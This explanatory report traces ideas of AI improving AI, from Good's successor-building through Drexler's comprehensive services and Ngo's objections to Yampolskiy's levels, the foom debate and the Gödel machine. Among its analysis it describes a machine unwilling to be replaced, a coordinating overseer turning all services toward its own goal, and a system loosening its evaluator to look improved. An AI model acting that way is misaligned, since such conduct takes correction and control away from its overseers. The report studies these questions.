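# Recursive technology improvement and recursive self-improvement by an agent

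## Two accounts of AI improving AI

AI systems can do much of the work of building AI, such as writing code, running experiments and checking results. They can therefore help make better AI, which can then help with the next round of improvement. People often confuse two descriptions of this feedback.

In *recursive technology improvement*, AI systems automate the tasks of AI research and development, and the better AI that results is used for the same work. In *agent self-improvement*, one goal-directed system changes itself so that it becomes better at, among other things, making further changes. On the *process account*, what improves is a development process made up of people, programs, models, data and tests, while on the *agent account* it is a single agent. The process account resembles a workshop that uses its lathes to cut parts for better lathes. The workshop gets better at making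 lathes without any one lathe improving itself.

### Good's argument

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, according to a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The timeline attributes the mechanism of machines designing machines to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could start "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow.

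Later writers mostly quote a passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965, sometimes cited as Good 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is stronger than the premises allow, because they imply that the machine could design better ones but not how much better each would be or how long each design would take.

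The premises also don't require any program to rewrite itself, since one machine designs another. In the paper's abstract, the later machines would "all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", in the plural, and the first ultraintelligent machine could run unchanged for years while the machines it produced designed the next ones. This report calls this arrangement *successor-building*, in which a system designs or trains a separate system that takes over its role. In *self-modification*, a system instead changes its own code, numerical parameters or memory and keeps running in the changed form.

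Good knew the difference between building a successor and modifying oneself. In a popular essay that came between the two papers, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then that of a baby, then that of "the baby Newton and better". They build a successor by educating the machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. But a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, so Good suggested letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He introduced self-modification to solve a problem of motive, which exists only if the machine cares whether it continues.

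In the same essay, Good wrote that if machines communicated tightly enough to act as one, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The essay is a light one, in which he guessed 1978 as the date for all this, and he didn't develop either point, but both turn out to be hard to avoid.

### From one agent to many services

Good's text offers some support for the reading in which a single machine does everything. In the sentence after he describes the intelligence explosion, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Requiring the machine to be docile treats it as a single machine with dispositions of its own.

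Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, focused on a single machine improving itself and coined the term "seed AI". LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, defines the term in its glossary entry *Seed AI* as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system competent across the whole range of intellectual tasks) that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Unlike Good's passage, this definition has the machine redesign itself, specifies editing source code as the means, and gives people no part in the process. In the chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that artificial minds could have several basic advantages over evolved ones, especially in recursive self-improvement, because people have improved their knowledge and tools with brains they could not redesign,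 while a program might redesign the part of itself that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky (2006), in a message to a mailing list, dated the text to 2002 and added that many of his opinions had changed since.

In this literature, an *agent* is a system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal and adjusts them as the situation changes. A modest example is a program that, when asked to book a cheap flight, searches, compares prices, pays, and tries a second airline if the first payment fails. A program that only translates one French sentence into English is hardly an agent. Agency is a matter of degree, and the agents in older discussions of AI risk are at the high end, with goals that concern the wider world and extend indefinitely into the future.

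The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a crossover point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from the system itself rather than from its developers. He allowed that the system might do this by conducting AI research, which is a broader notion than editing source code. Some retellings were narrower. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes the intelligence explosion as an event in which "an A.I. gains the ability to improve itself", whereas in Good's account one machine designs another.

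Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, again separated recursive improvement from the idea of a self-improving agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report written largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. He accepted Good's feedback process as "quite general and plausible" but objected to the "widespread (yet questionable) assumption" that it would take the form of one particular system transforming itself. He argued that AI research could automate its own tasks one by one, without a self-improving agent.

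Drexler calls his alternative *Comprehensive AI Services*, or CAIS. It models general AI as an open-ended collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. A *service* is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the component that plans the route provides a service to the component that steers. Drexler's standing example is translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the translated text. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry and still do nothing except translate.

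*AI research and development* is the work that produces such systems. It includes devising training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), searching for better network designs and designing chips. It also includes consulting customers, prototyping, testing and monitoring. For example, if a hospital wants software to sort X-ray images by urgency, under CAIS one service interprets the request and asks what the hospital means by "urgent", another proposes designs, others build and test the candidates, and another monitors the finished product in use and reports failures back. Drexler writes that "stable systems build stable systems": the services need not change while they build the X-ray sorter, and the sorter need not be able to develop AI.

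CAIS allows for agents. People will want systems that plan and act, and the development services can supply them as one kind of product among others. But in this model, progress does not depend on an agent driving it. An agent can also be a service, as when a program books a journey for a client. Drexler reserved the language of goals for systems that act on their own account, with no outside client to give the action its purpose.

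Drexler was also content for people to use the word "self-modification" when new code automatically replaces the old version and it is convenient to regard that replacement as internal to the system. He thought self-modification a poor default, because developers usually get better results by pooling data from many copies of a system, building an upgrade centrally and testing it before release. But his condition about convenience means that whether an upgrade counts as self-modification depends on where someone draws the *system boundary*, the line that decides which parts count as inside the system that improves. This is the same issue that Good called a "matter of definition" in 1962.

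### Weights, scaffold and evaluator

Early accounts of agent self-improvement described a program editing its own source code. Present systems are built differently, so saying that one "rewrote itself" can refer to several different events.

A language model's *weights* are its numerical parameters. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the model's outputs are right more often, and most of what the model can do depends on them. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code, prompts and tools through which the model acts. The same weights can be used in a chat window, where the model produces text for a person to read, or in a program that lets the model open files, run tests and read error messages. The model can do things in the program that it can't do in the chat window.

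*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows both parts changing. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into their text editors. Agents then began editing whole files, and by the time of the essay they ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. Better weights account for some of this, but even a model with very good weights can't run code unless someone has given it a place to run it.

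The third part is the *evaluator*: the test, metric, model or person that decides whether a proposed change stays. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The evaluator is a clock and a fixed set of correctness checks, which people chose in advance. An engineer who reads a colleague's change before accepting it is also an evaluator. An automated Claude reviewer now has a similar role, looking for defects in proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's codebase. This reviewer is itself a product of the development work it helps to evaluate.

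The seed-AI definition treats what is changed as a single object called "source code", so it does not distinguish between three cases. An AI system that rewrites its own instructions changes its scaffold but not its weights. One that trains a new model produces new weights, perhaps without changing its own. One that loosens the test its changes have to pass alters the evaluator, and may look much improved without being any better.

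### What the term names in 2026

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company adds that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable. The wording is close to that of older definitions, but the meaning has shifted. Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites itself, whereas a system that meets Anthropic's definition builds a successor that takes over from it, which is closer to what Good described in 1965.

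The essay, however, shifts between different pictures of the process. Its title refers to AI building "itself". One passage describes future versions of Claude "continuously improved by Claude itself", but "Claude" names a line of models with different weights, so one Claude can train another without any model having changed. Elsewhere Anthropic describes an expanding "virtual lab" run by multiple AI systems, with people overseeing and verifying its work. A few sentences later, the essay refers to a world that "the self-improving model" might dominate. It thus treats a laboratory and a model as the subject of the same process, although they are different sorts of thing.

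Anthropic's definition also differs from Drexler's distinction because it depends on whether people still direct the work, not on whether the thing improving is an agent or a process. The essay describes one future where AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge results, and Anthropic thinks the present evidence points that way. It reserves the name "full recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building their successors without people in that role. Neither question settles the other, since a development process could run without human direction and have no single agent in charge, while an agent could rewrite its own scaffold but need a person to approve each change. Drexler expected automation to arrive piecemeal, so on his account the partly automated laboratory is already a case of recursive technology improvement.

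Other laboratories may use the term differently, but Anthropic's usage alone is enough to confuse arguments about "recursive self-improvement". Critics may show that no present model rewrites its own source code, but this is little evidence against what Anthropic describes. Nor does the amount of code that models now write show that any agent is improving itself.

The thing that improves could be a set of weights, a model together with its scaffold, or a whole laboratory with its staff and computers. The choice affects which safety problems one can describe. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intended) could compound as models build successors. Someone who thinks in terms of a single agent will ask whether the same aims persist from one version to the next (*goal continuity*), while someone who thinks in terms of a development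 process will ask which evaluator approved the successor and who had the authority to stop it. Drexler expected his model to shift attention from what AI systems might choose to do towards what people might choose to do with them. Each description helps people see some dangers but may give them no way to state others.

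## Recursive technology improvement in Drexler's framework

Drexler's case for improvement without a self-improving agent starts from a short deduction about tasks. Drexler treats research and development as something people can take apart. It consists of many tasks, and someone can inspect one of them, reorganise it and automate part of it while the rest carries on as before. The deduction has two premises and a conclusion:

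1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, step by step.
2. The AI research and development tasks that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all AI research and development tasks, step by step.

The second premise is close to true by definition, because people have to do any task that machines don't yet do. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler doesn't try to prove. He introduces it "by hypothesis" and offers the argument to readers who already take advanced AI seriously. Someone who thinks that inventing a new kind of neural network will always need a person can consistently reject the conclusion. However, anyone who expects machines to match people at everything must also expect them to match people at AI research.

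In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler recalled a senior person at the AI laboratory DeepMind telling him that one research job, choosing hyperparameters, would require human judgment. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training starts, such as how far each training step may move the weights. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A paper from DeepMind then described an automatic method that did the job better than people. One job is weak evidence for a claim about all of them, but the story shows how Drexler uses the deduction. When someone names a research task as an exception, he asks what makes it different from other human tasks.

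The other examples in the 2019 report are modest. Programs had searched for better network designs and better rules for adjusting weights, but people still had to define the range of options to search. Drexler expected that defining new ranges, like fundamental invention generally, would depend on human insight for some time. He thought partial automation still mattered because it lets researchers build and test their ideas sooner, including ideas for automating more of the work. Anthropic reports delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, which is consistent with Drexler's account but doesn't prove that AI systems will eventually do all of it.

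AI research can improve recursively because its products can do AI research. Drexler points out that an "AI builder", a system that builds AI systems, is itself a product of research and development, as are the systems that carry out exploratory research. A better builder can help to build the next one. This is a *closed loop*, in which the thing improved in one round helps to make the improvements in the next. Automating every task in an industry isn't enough to create such a loop. A bakery could automate mixing, baking and delivery without getting any better at automation, because bread plays no part in building ovens.

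Drexler writes that the loop could raise "the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort" without obvious bound. This yield can rise without AI advancing any faster. If a laboratory makes the same progress each year with half the staff, its yield doubles. If progress stays steady as the staff shrinks towards zero, the yield grows without limit. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler also expects the feedback to tighten until AI develops at a pace with no obvious limits. His argument about yield doesn't establish this, because the pace also depends on how much one round of improvement helps the next and on resources such as computing power.

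### From research to application

Drexler's pipeline has three stages. Research produces components and techniques, development combines them into a working system, and application uses that system to get results for someone. At each stage, people or programs optimise a product against some measure of performance.

The software from the previous section that sorts hospital X-rays by urgency could be developed in several steps. A research group finds a training method that needs fewer labelled images. Developers combine this method with an existing image-recognition network and a collection of X-rays that doctors have graded. They train a sorter, measure how often it ranks an urgent case too low, and revise it. The hospital then runs the finished sorter on new patients' X-rays. AI systems could take over any of these steps, including inventing new components and performance measures, and people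 could stay involved in any of them. Drexler expects people to move gradually from doing the technical work to describing what they want and evaluating what they get.

The research group can also use the training method to train a better code-writing model, which then helps the group look for still better methods. The sorter plays no part in making AI. Drexler therefore separates *basic technology*, such as algorithms, training methods and research tools, from *applications*, which act on the wider world. The recursive loop both produces and uses basic technology, while application developers use what the loop produces outside it.

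Drexler uses this separation to answer the worry that, if human involvement slows research down, laboratories in a race may remove humans from it and accept more risk. He replies that the speed comes from basic technology, while people who worry about risk are usually thinking of applications, where finding out what people want is part of the job rather than a delay.

Drexler also distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. *Participation* means doing a step inside the loop, which can slow it down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching things like information flows, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that someone can intervene. Drexler argues that guidance and monitoring can go on outside the loop without slowing it. That seems right as long as nothing goes wrong, but a monitor who finds a serious fault may have to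 stop the loop, which would set back a laboratory in a race.

The separation also suits some tools better than others. A program that searches for network designs does little outside AI development, but a language model that writes code can help both researchers and paying customers with the same weights, so it is both basic technology and an application. Drexler says only that recursive research "need not" have direct effects on the world. Whether it does depends on how a laboratory runs its research systems. For example, a system with internet access can affect the world before anyone has released a product.

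### Stable systems and the missing self

A collection of stable systems can keep improving because each version stays fixed while new versions replace it. For example, version 1 of a builder trains version 2 without changing itself. Developers test version 2 and, if it passes, give it the job of training version 3. The work of building AI improves without any system modifying itself. This is successor-building, the simplest case of Drexler's principle that "stable systems build stable systems".

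Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they reason from human learning. Human brains are sealed inside skulls, so learning to program seems different in kind from programming a machine. In software, the two need not differ. Developing a capability means implementing a system that has it, which need not change the system doing the implementing. People also keep learning as they act, whereas a released AI system can be fixed software that applies the results of earlier training.

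Separating development from use also lets developers apply far more computation to building a system than it needs for one task. It lets them pool data from many copies as well, which is one of Drexler's reasons for preferring central upgrades to self-modification. If N self-driving cars send data to one developer, the developer gathers experience N times as fast as a single car could, and each car bears only 1/N of some shared costs. A car that rewrote itself using only its own journeys would lose both advantages. This argument is convincing where many copies do similar work, as cars do, but weaker for a one-off system with an unusual job.

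Drexler says this model has "no locus of activity" that corresponds to recursive *self*-improvement. The search program improves network designs rather than itself, the builder makes other systems, and the training method is a procedure that does nothing until someone runs it. The improvement occurs across the whole arrangement rather than in any single part, much as researchers today improve one another's tools.

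No part of Drexler's model improves itself, because he specified the model that way. Someone could still draw the system boundary around the whole process and call everything inside it the self. Drexler answers that drawing a boundary around a system doesn't simplify its contents. The boundary would contain the same programs, people and tests, still only loosely connected.

### What follows about agents

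According to the automation argument, AI systems could do all the tasks of AI research. Its premises and conclusion could all be true whether a thousand narrow programs shared the work or a single agent did everything. The argument therefore shows that recursive improvement is possible without a self-modifying agent, but it doesn't establish whether any actual process will contain one.

In the talk, Drexler concluded that a technology base "is not inherently in itself an agent". In the 2019 report he went further and wrote that general-purpose, self-transforming agents have no natural role in AI research and development. This stronger claim needs extra premises, and he adds that research tasks are loosely coupled and that none of them requires universal competence. For example, a system can design chips without knowing how to consult a customer.

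These premises count against a *universal* agent more than against agents in general. A program that plans a week of experiments, runs them and abandons the unpromising ones would probably count as an agent by the loose test Drexler offered in the talk, since it plans and acts towards a goal. It would also be a working component of AI research, even if it never changed itself and could do nothing else. Finding agents in a laboratory therefore doesn't refute Drexler, though a process that uses them looks less like the translation service he uses as his standard example.

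Drexler's second argument is that AI would speed up ordinary research before anyone could build a self-improving agent. In the usual story of runaway AI, a system first becomes good at improving AI and only later gains the broader skills it would need to seize power. Less capable systems would come before it, and developers would learn from them how to train and apply such systems. Developers would then use the new ability on particular development tasks. By the time anyone could combine these abilities in one self-improving agent, the research process would already have most of the benefit.

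This argument holds only if the ability arrives gradually and developers can decide how to use it. Even then, it shows only which development is likely to come first. Drexler thought someone would probably eventually build the agents he considered unnecessary, unless others actively prevented it. He also warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

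### Whether a self-transforming agent is harder to build

Drexler also claims that a self-transforming agent would be "strictly more difficult" to build than an automated research process, and so can't be on the shortest path to rapid improvement. He argues that an agent capable of open-ended self-improvement must do all the work of research and development, including devising algorithms and training and testing candidates. Putting this work inside an agent removes none of it, and also requires the parts to be tightly integrated and the whole system to run autonomously and act in the world. He thinks the idea of a self-improving agent looks simple only because it hides the research process the agent would have to contain.

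A little notation shows how much this proves. Let D(S) be the least effort needed to build some system that meets a specification S. Let R be the specification "automates AI research and development", and let A be "automates AI research and development inside a single autonomous agent". Any system that meets A also meets R, so

D(R) ≤ D(A).

An agent can't be easier to build than the easiest automated research process, because the agent would itself be such a process. But the two could take equal effort if the easiest way to automate research were to build an agent. Drexler's claim that building the agent is "strictly more difficult" therefore needs the further premise that some collection of separate components takes less effort to build than any suitable agent.

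In 2019, Drexler had reason to count integration as an added burden. Developers who needed a system that could both see and plan usually combined a vision component with a planning component, and he expected them to keep building broad abilities out of narrower ones. Large language models make this premise less secure, because a single model can write code, suggest an experiment and comment on the results, which removes some of the integration work. Developers still have to make the model work reliably towards a goal over a long period. Whether that takes more effort than connecting many specialised tools is a practical question, and the answer could change with the next generation of models.

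A self-improving agent also probably does not need to contain every ability that research requires. A company can improve its machines without making its own steel. Similarly, an agent might rent computing power, use published algorithms and pay other services to run its tests, as long as it could choose well among them. Drexler's argument is strong against the agent he describes, which contains all these abilities, but much weaker against an agent that can use outside research services.

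### Ngo's objection

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and doubted that the services would stay separate. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo 2019), he agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything. But he thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

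Part of Ngo's case is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that an advanced system might well have modules, but he doubted that people could specify, or even understand, what each module did and how the modules should connect without falling behind developers who let training determine all of this. He added that if any part that does useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

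Ngo also thought there would be pressure to merge services even where tasks can be divided. Different services may need many of the same abilities, and one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly could then be more efficient. Companies would also have a reason to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out, the company gains nothing by keeping the executive. The narrow systems may then become one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value.

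Finally, something has to combine the services when a new task comes along. Ngo called this an overseer and thought it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer pursued a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve it.

According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that the shareholder-value kind of consolidation was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say the overseer could be made of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one. Drexler's report gives some support to this guess. He expected comprehensive services to include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface, so that from outside they might look much like one well-behaved general agent.

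But an overseer built out of parts could still be what Ngo feared, if the parts together keep to one plan for months and direct every other service towards it. It would be safer if each coordinating task ended at a set point and returned the decision to a client. Drexler described something like this in his talk. AI systems would prepare strategic options with different trade-offs, and the people at the top would choose among them, because strategy unfolds slowly enough to allow it and because they wouldn't want to give up their power. This is a good reason to expect present executives to hold on to their jobs, but a weaker reason to expect investors to keep them or new companies to hire any.

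Ngo's objection doesn't refute the automation argument, because it concerns where the process leads and not whether it can start without an agent. A research process might improve for years as Drexler describes, then produce or become an agent that takes over the improvement. In that case, Drexler would be right about the earlier period and Ngo about the later one.

### Drexler's later essay

Drexler restated the distinction in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*. He now calls the process "systemic recursive improvement" and contrasts it with a "legacy view" in which a monolithic entity modifies itself until it is superintelligent. He now emphasises friction in research rather than the list of tasks. As specialised tools take over routine work, research takes less effort and new tasks come within reach.

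Drexler's first example is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Researchers once derived the formulas for this by hand for each family of models. A software package called Theano and its successors automated this work and opened the field to many more people. He writes that this automation, together with large datasets and fast graphics processors, set off the deep learning revolution.

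The example shows how much one tool can speed up a field, but it isn't a closed loop. Theano was ordinary software, and the neural networks it made possible didn't have to help write its successors. Recursion in Drexler's sense requires tools that are AI systems and that improve through the research they speed up. He says the tools are "often" of this kind, and his better examples include automated searches for network designs. He also describes the feedback as "human-mediated", so people still connect many of the steps.

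Drexler notes that removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. For example, if AI systems did nine tenths of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only ten times faster. The last few human tasks can therefore affect the pace more than all the tasks already automated.

Drexler sounds more confident about the comprehensive automation of research than he did in 2019. He now calls it a question of "timelines, not outcomes", where he earlier wrote "by hypothesis", but it still depends on the expectation that AI will eventually match human abilities across technical fields. He also now gives general language models a large part in the process. They interpret requests, propose solutions, judge results, use tools and help to train other models, jobs that his earlier report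 mostly spread across separate services. He maintains that recursive improvement doesn't depend on any one tool being general, since coordinating tools is itself a task and generality can belong to a whole system.

In a footnote to the essay, Drexler also briefly answers people who expect this distributed ecosystem to collapse into a single, willful agent. He writes that "strenuous, intelligent, and (in my view) probably adequate effort" now opposes that outcome, but doesn't say whose effort he means. In 2019 his main answer was that such an agent would offer its builders little that services could not. He still thinks so, and says he can't fathom why anyone would deliberately build one. But if it takes strenuous effort to keep the ecosystem distributed, then the structure of research tasks is not enough to do so, and the outcome depends partly on whether that effort succeeds.

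## An agent that rewrites itself

Drexler saw little incentive to build a self-improving agent. Yudkowsky took such agents seriously because he thought a program that could redesign its own thinking might improve in a way that people with good tools never have.

An agent improves itself, in this sense, if it changes itself and the change leaves it better at making further changes. If a chess program adds openings to its library after every game, it changes itself and plays better, but it gets no better at reprogramming itself. Let c(V) be how well version V of the agent does its ordinary work, and m(V) how well it produces better versions. In the chess program, c rises and m stays the same, but agent self-improvement requires m to rise too.

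### Yampolskiy's three levels

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted self-changing programs into three levels. He uses "self-modification" only for the lowest level, where the changes improve nothing, although programs at the higher levels also change themselves. At the lowest level, some computer viruses rewrite their code when they copy themselves so that security software won't recognise them, but each copy does what the last one did, so neither c nor m changes.

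The middle level is improvement within a fixed algorithm. Suppose a delivery company's route planner tunes its own settings with a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of candidate settings, mixes the best ones and scores the results again. The routes get shorter, but the way the planner mixes and scores doesn't change. Yampolskiy expects such gains to shrink, because the program finds the easy ones early. Some developers call systems at this level "recursive" anyway. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that retrains a language model in rounds to make it safer. They explain that they use "recursive" in a bounded sense, because the search procedure and the evaluation stay fixed and only the model changes.

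The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better than the last at producing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) still finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level. In a hypothetical example, a program speeds itself up by trying random edits to its own code, and one edit in a thousand helps. Eventually an edit replaces the random guessing with a method that learns from past successes, and after that one edit in a hundred helps. If the program uses the new method to find a still better method, m is rising.

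Yampolskiy does not count a program that buys more memory as recursively self-improving, because it has more resources but is no better at improving itself. Designing a faster kind of memory would count. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a program with twice the computing power can test twice as many edits to itself in a day.

An improver doesn't reach the top level just by being applied to itself. An optimising compiler, for example, translates the code people write into instructions for a processor and makes the result run faster. Yampolskiy supposes that such a compiler, run on its own source code, might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. The gains run out because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations as the old one.

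Yampolskiy also reports a stricter definition by Matt Mahoney, in which a program P₁ writes P₂, P₂ writes P₃ and so on, each doing better than the last on a fixed goal. Mahoney argued that the complexity of Pₙ, the length of the shortest program that can produce it, grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because anyone who has P₁ and the number n can rebuild Pₙ by running the chain, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n binary digits, or 20 for the millionth version. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But the proof only covers a program that takes in nothing from outside, not an AI that reads papers and runs experiments. A program of low complexity can also be very useful and very hard to find.

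### The fixed brain

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI progress in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Much of Yudkowsky's case concerned the human brain, which people have never been able to improve. Writing, universities and computers each made later inventions easier, but the brains that do the inventing are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago. An AI that understood its own design could change the part of itself that does the inventing, then use the changed part to look for the next change.

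Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that such a process would advance at a human pace. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of his argument later posted on LessWrong, says that a process that is good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when applied to itself. "Foom" is the debaters' word for explosively fast improvement.

He compared this with a chain reaction in uranium. To see why, suppose each unit of improvement leads to k more. Progress is steady only if k is very close to 1. If k is 0.2, a first gain of 50 units leads to 10 more, then 2, and the total never passes 62.5. If k is 1.1, the same gain leads to 55 more, then 60.5, and the total grows without limit.

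The arithmetic leaves out how long each round takes. If each took ten years, a process with a k of 1.1 would look slow for decades. The value of k can also fall as easy improvements run out. Yampolskiy notes that the argument assumes a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing its successors, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis". Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later made this the central issue. He called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. The report considers three possible courses, "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", instead of only flatline and foom.

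### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use some tools to improve others, he said, and these chains of aid can form loops. UberTool finds a set of tools that improve one another especially well, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Sets of tools sometimes improve one another in bursts, he wrote, but these bursts usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

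Douglas Engelbart's work was the nearest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built the tools and used them. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

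Hanson doubted that a few more brilliant ideas, or even a trip forward in time to see modern software, would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If that rules out a small team taking over the world with its tools, he asked, why should a small team of AI minds, or a single AI mind, be different?

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. Cutting and pasting is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, so suppose Engelbart expected it to make writers 20% more productive. If nine tenths of the work he blamed on the typewriter was actually thinking up good sentences and arguments, the gain would be only 2%. The hard creative work happens "in the shower", in parts of the brain that a computer mouse doesn't improve. Engelbart's tools therefore gave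 a single boost, like the compiler.

He also argued that a team can't pull far ahead of a world with a thousand times as many brains if it creates only 1% of the progress it relies on. A 50% improvement in the team's own work would then add only 0.5% overall. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

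This is a good explanation of why Engelbart's programme stalled, though the percentages are invented. It doesn't show that an AI would do better. Even an AI that could redesign its own thinking would still need to find Hanson's thousands of small insights. Yampolskiy reports a similar objection from the writer J. Storrs Hall, who thought an AI should earn money and buy improved hardware rather than design its own, because it couldn't compete with a company like Intel.

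One possible reply is that an AI can copy itself. Thousands of copies could replace a community of builders, at least if they didn't all make the same mistakes. It would be harder for them to replace the users, who discover a tool's flaws by using it in ways its makers never thought of. In the comments on one post, Yudkowsky suggested "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes its own input, as a reason some competitors pull ahead. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

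### The Gödel machine

Neither side of that debate had a specific design for a self-improving agent to argue about, although one already existed on paper. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

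1. Its designers give it a utility function, u, which scores its prospects. A typical choice is the total reward r it can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T: u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].
2. They also give it axioms. These describe the hardware, the cost of running each instruction, whatever anyone knows about the environment, the utility function and the machine's own initial program.
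3. Part of the initial program deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. Another part, the *proof searcher*, writes candidate replacement programs and tries to prove theorems about them from the axioms.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that, at some time t₁, u(switch to the candidate) > u(keep running the present program).
5. If it finds a proof early enough, the machine hands control to the candidate at t₁. The candidate may overwrite the whole program, including the proof searcher. Until then, the search continues.

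The inequality is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a machine that keeps running its present program also keeps searching, and the right-hand side already includes the value of any better replacement it might find later. If the machine can prove that it should switch, then switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal", but only relative to the machine's axioms, resources and searcher, so there may be better programs that the machine would never find.

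Some proofs could be easy, because the machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one part of the proof searcher. If the machine has a long life ahead, this clearly saves more time than it takes to install. The change also raises m, since the machine can now search for further rewrites faster. And because the proof covers everything that follows from the switch, including later rewrites, the machine doesn't need a second program to improve the improver and a third to improve the second. But there may be no long series of improvements, because a Gödel machine could make one provable change and then search for the rest of its life without finding another.

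No practical system meets the condition for switching. Suppose a coding assistant built on a language model proposes new instructions for itself. To prove that it should adopt them, it would need axioms about its future users and the software they will ask it to work on. It would also need to prove how billions of weights would respond to requests nobody has made yet. Developers can write down the arithmetic a neural network performs, but they can't prove what results it will produce over years of use. The search for a proof also takes time and computing power, which count against the benefit of switching. Schmidhuber accepts that a machine with limited resources can't use an improvement unless it can prove within those limits that the improvement is worthwhile. Gödel's work on unprovable truths implies that even a machine with unlimited resources would have to pass up some good changes.

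Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because if no proof exists then "humans cannot do much either". But people often improve things without proof. An engineer who adopts a training method because it did better in 18 of 20 trials has good evidence but no proof. Zhang and colleagues report that builders of practical systems have also replaced proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. These builders lose the guarantee about later rewrites, so a change may raise the agent's score but make it worse at finding further improvements.

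### A loop with many parts

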